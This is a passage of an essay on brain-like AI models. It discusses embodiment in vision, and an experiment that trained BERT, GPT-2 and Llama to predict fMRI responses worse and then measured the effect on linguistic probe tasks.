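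The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* gives a fuller version of the argument about bodies. It describes a dead trout that undulates and surges upstream towards a rock, purely because of how its body interacts with the current. A network trained to produce the same movement could do it very differently from a living fish's brain, which only has to add to what the body already does. The essay also criticises models in which visual information flows in one direction from the eye. The lateral geniculate nucleus relays signals from the retina to the visual cortex, but most of its inputs come from elsewhere, including the visual cortex itself.

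This is a problem for much of the data on vision. NSD's volunteers lay still and kept their eyes on one point, so a model can fit their scans without representing how people move their eyes to find things out. More scans of the same kind wouldn't reveal the omission. The essay asks the builders of large brain models to include each animal's body in detail, but it doesn't reject such models. Mineault's shared data could include recordings of the body. To test whether the body matters for vision, researchers could record from animals that move freely, then check whether a model with a body predicts activity that an equally large model without one can't.

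### Training a language model to predict the brain badly

If a network's resemblance to the brain reflects something important about how it works, removing that resemblance might affect what the network can do. Merlin and Toneva (2026) tested this in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* with BERT, the smallest GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. They used fMRI scans of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*.

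They attached a second output to each model that tried to predict the scans from its activations. During training, this output learned to predict as well as it could, but the training signal changed sign before it reached the rest of the model. The model therefore changed in whatever way made the scans harder to predict. At the same time, it continued its ordinary language training on the same text. The loss was

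*L* = 0.1 *L*<sub>lm</sub> + 10 *L*<sub>ba</sub>

where *L*<sub>lm</sub> is the usual language-modelling loss and *L*<sub>ba</sub> is minus the average squared correlation between predicted and actual brain responses.

Control models went through the same procedure with the brain scans in scrambled order, so the scans no longer matched the text. Merlin and Toneva compared a model with its control only if the two did not differ significantly at language modelling and the control predicted the brain significantly less well. For BERT and *Harry Potter*, the pairs for six of the eight readers met both conditions.

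They then tested the models on more than 200 datasets covering syntax, word structure, meaning, reasoning and how sentences connect. Overall, the misaligned models did significantly worse than the controls, with the largest losses in syntax and meaning. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama, but narrowly missed significance for GPT-2 trained on *Harry Potter* (*P* = 0.055). Models trained to predict the brain better did better than the other fine-tuned models in all five areas, which makes it less likely that the losses were just damage from an unusual kind of training.

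Merlin and Toneva's experiment supports the claim that the information which predicts brain responses overlaps with information useful for language tasks. This is weaker than their conclusion, that a language model needs alignment with the brain to keep its linguistic competence. We would expect the overlap if the brain and language models both rely on generally useful features, as Antonello and Huth proposed. Removing the information that predicts brain scans would then also remove some information about grammar and word meaning, whether or not the model had used it as the brain does.

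The scrambled control can't rule this out, because scrambled scans contain no information about the text that the model could lose. A stronger control would remove an equal amount of text-related information chosen without brain data, such as features from a translation model. If removing the brain-based information still did more harm, that would be much better evidence that the resemblance to the brain matters.

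Each test also measures only whether a small classifier can read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's activations, which is a narrower question than what the model can do. The model might store this information in a form the classifier can't read, or store it without using it when it generates text.

### Evidence and explanation

More data could settle several of these disputes. Researchers can test whether a network predicts IT through shape or texture, whether TRIBE v2 correctly predicts the results of new experiments, and whether regions that interact in Noema also interact in a brain. They can also measure how much a network and the brain have in common. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist interviewed in *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (Rajpal, 2026), expects the two to share some tools and to differ completely in others. But she thinks the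 real challenge will be deciding whether to call what they both do thinking, a question that brain scans can't settle.

Even perfect predictions would not settle the disagreement about what a model is for. If a network predicted the response of every V4 neuron to every image, including those in Bowers's controlled experiments, the Brain-Score researchers would have good reason to call it an excellent model of V4. Guest and van Rooij (2026), in *On Models, Prediction, and Scientific Roles Thereof*, reject that standard. They argue that a cognitive model is meant to connect a theory with data, and that researchers shouldn't require it to make numerical predictions or confuse it with a statistical model fitted to the data.

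The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* proposes a different standard, an account compact enough to apply to new problems. Its example is the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up until it triggers a decision. Psychologists developed it to explain people's choices, and it later helped explain why some neurons in the parietal lobe gradually increase their firing. A network that only predicts V4 responses might offer no such account, however accurate it is. But an accurate network can lead to one, as it did for Cowley and colleagues when they made theirs small enough to analyze.
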